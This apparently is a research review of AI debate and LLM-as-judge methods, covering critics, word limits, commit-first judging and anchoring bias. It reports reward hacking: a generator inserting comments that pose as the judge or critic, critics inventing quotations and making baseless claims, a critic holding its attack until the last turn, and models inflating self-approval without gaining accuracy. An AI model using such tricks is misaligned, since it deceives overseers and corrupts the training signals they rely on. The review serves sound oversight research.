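The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the true reward, though that is only 2 points of accuracy. It also kept the judge and the generator accurate for much longer. Without it, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate, and the generator's accuracy fell even as its reward rose. Someone training a model on work that is hard to check wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the 2 points suggest.

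The baseline generator learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The generator trained against a critic didn't learn to do this, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

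Debate training was also set up to learn more slowly, with a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only about half of each batch used to train the generator. This may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, and slowing the baseline in the same way would show how much. The reported 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is too high, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

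### Why the critic needs a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections until it won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. However, even 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error.

One version of the critic's prompt told it to be honest, confirming correct solutions and raising only serious flaws. The critic still stopped conceding as training went on, because it received no reward when the generator won. The reward also overrode a prompt that told the generator to give wrong answers, and the generator learned to solve the problems instead. This is a fairly mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a habit learned in earlier training.

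Whether rebuttals helped depended on the judge. With the normal judge, letting the generator reply to the critic made no difference, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. But when the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, a reply helped keep the judge's verdicts and the generator's accuracy from getting worse. Against this weakened judge, the critic had learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that the generator had misread the question, which the generator could point out in its reply. The critics in Elasky's experiment weren't trained to win, so they probably made fewer false claims for the proposer to rebut.

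Another experiment in 2026 trained Qwen3-30B to debate easier math problems, and the critic's objections became harsh and baseless. In some runs, the critic agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy still rose. This is possible because training responds to differences in reward. A judge that accepts 10% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones is terrible, but right answers still get more reward on average.

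Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the different outcome to the easier problems, which the Qwen model could mostly solve before training. The word limit may matter at least as much, because their own runs without one went wrong in a similar way.

They also trained a critic with the true answers. It learned well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. A critic can evidently recognize a wrong solution without being able to persuade the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts are too noisy or too resistant to change.

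### Whether the judge should decide first

A judge that reads the arguments before working on the problem may never form its own view. Zhou (2026) tested a remedy in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using single answers without a debate. Zhou trained small Qwen models on grade-school math with their own approval as the reward. Their pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while their accuracy stayed at about 20%.

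When told to recalculate before deciding, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first and could accept only a matching one, even though the other answer was still in view.

A judge that follows this rule can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If its own answer is truly independent, then

false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy,

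where both figures refer to the problems that the other model got wrong. Here the limit was about 7%. The judge that was told to recalculate went far above it, so the answer it had read must have influenced its calculation.

Other opinions can influence a judge in the same way. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight judges changed their ratings when the prompt included random scores presented as the results of earlier evaluations. In a test with GPT-4.1, neither a warning nor a request for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

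Committing first is a disadvantage when the judge is wrong. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had one model write Python functions over 12 rounds and kept the two best-scoring functions each time. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel then used hidden tests to count how many of the 96 functions in each run had scored high despite being wrong.

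| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge that commits first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging time intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations such as "2h30m" | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line and described what it did, but praised it. On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input, so the search favored functions with the same fault.

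Gozel recommends having the judge solve a task a few times and scoring its solutions with tests it hasn't seen. This costs pennies. The check correctly flagged the duration task, which the judge failed in all three attempts. The result was less clear for the interval task, which the judge solved in only one of three attempts. The perfect result on that task may have needed some luck, since the judge commits to a single solution per run. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, so the more capable model isn't always the safer judge. None of the 24 relevant judge setups that Gozel found in popular evaluation software has the judge commit to a solution first.

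Nobody seems to have properly tested whether a debate judge does better if it answers before reading any arguments. The judges in Carro's experiments and the people in those by Rahman and by Recchia all answered first, but none of these studies had a comparison group that didn't. An early answer could protect a judge from a persuasive falsehood or make it defend its first mistake. It could also make the judge easier to sway, since models often give in when someone objects to an answer they have already given in the same conversation.

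Zhou's matching rule wouldn't suit a weak judge. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, solved 12.5% of the ARC puzzles alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. If Flash accepted only answers that matched its own, it could approve at most a fifth of Pro's correct answers. Yet with a critic's help, Flash had the highest macro-F1 in the experiment. A weak judge might do better to commit to the answer to a smaller question that it can get right. For the working-day function, it could write down that Monday to Friday should give 5 before reading either side's argument, then check which side's account of the code fits.
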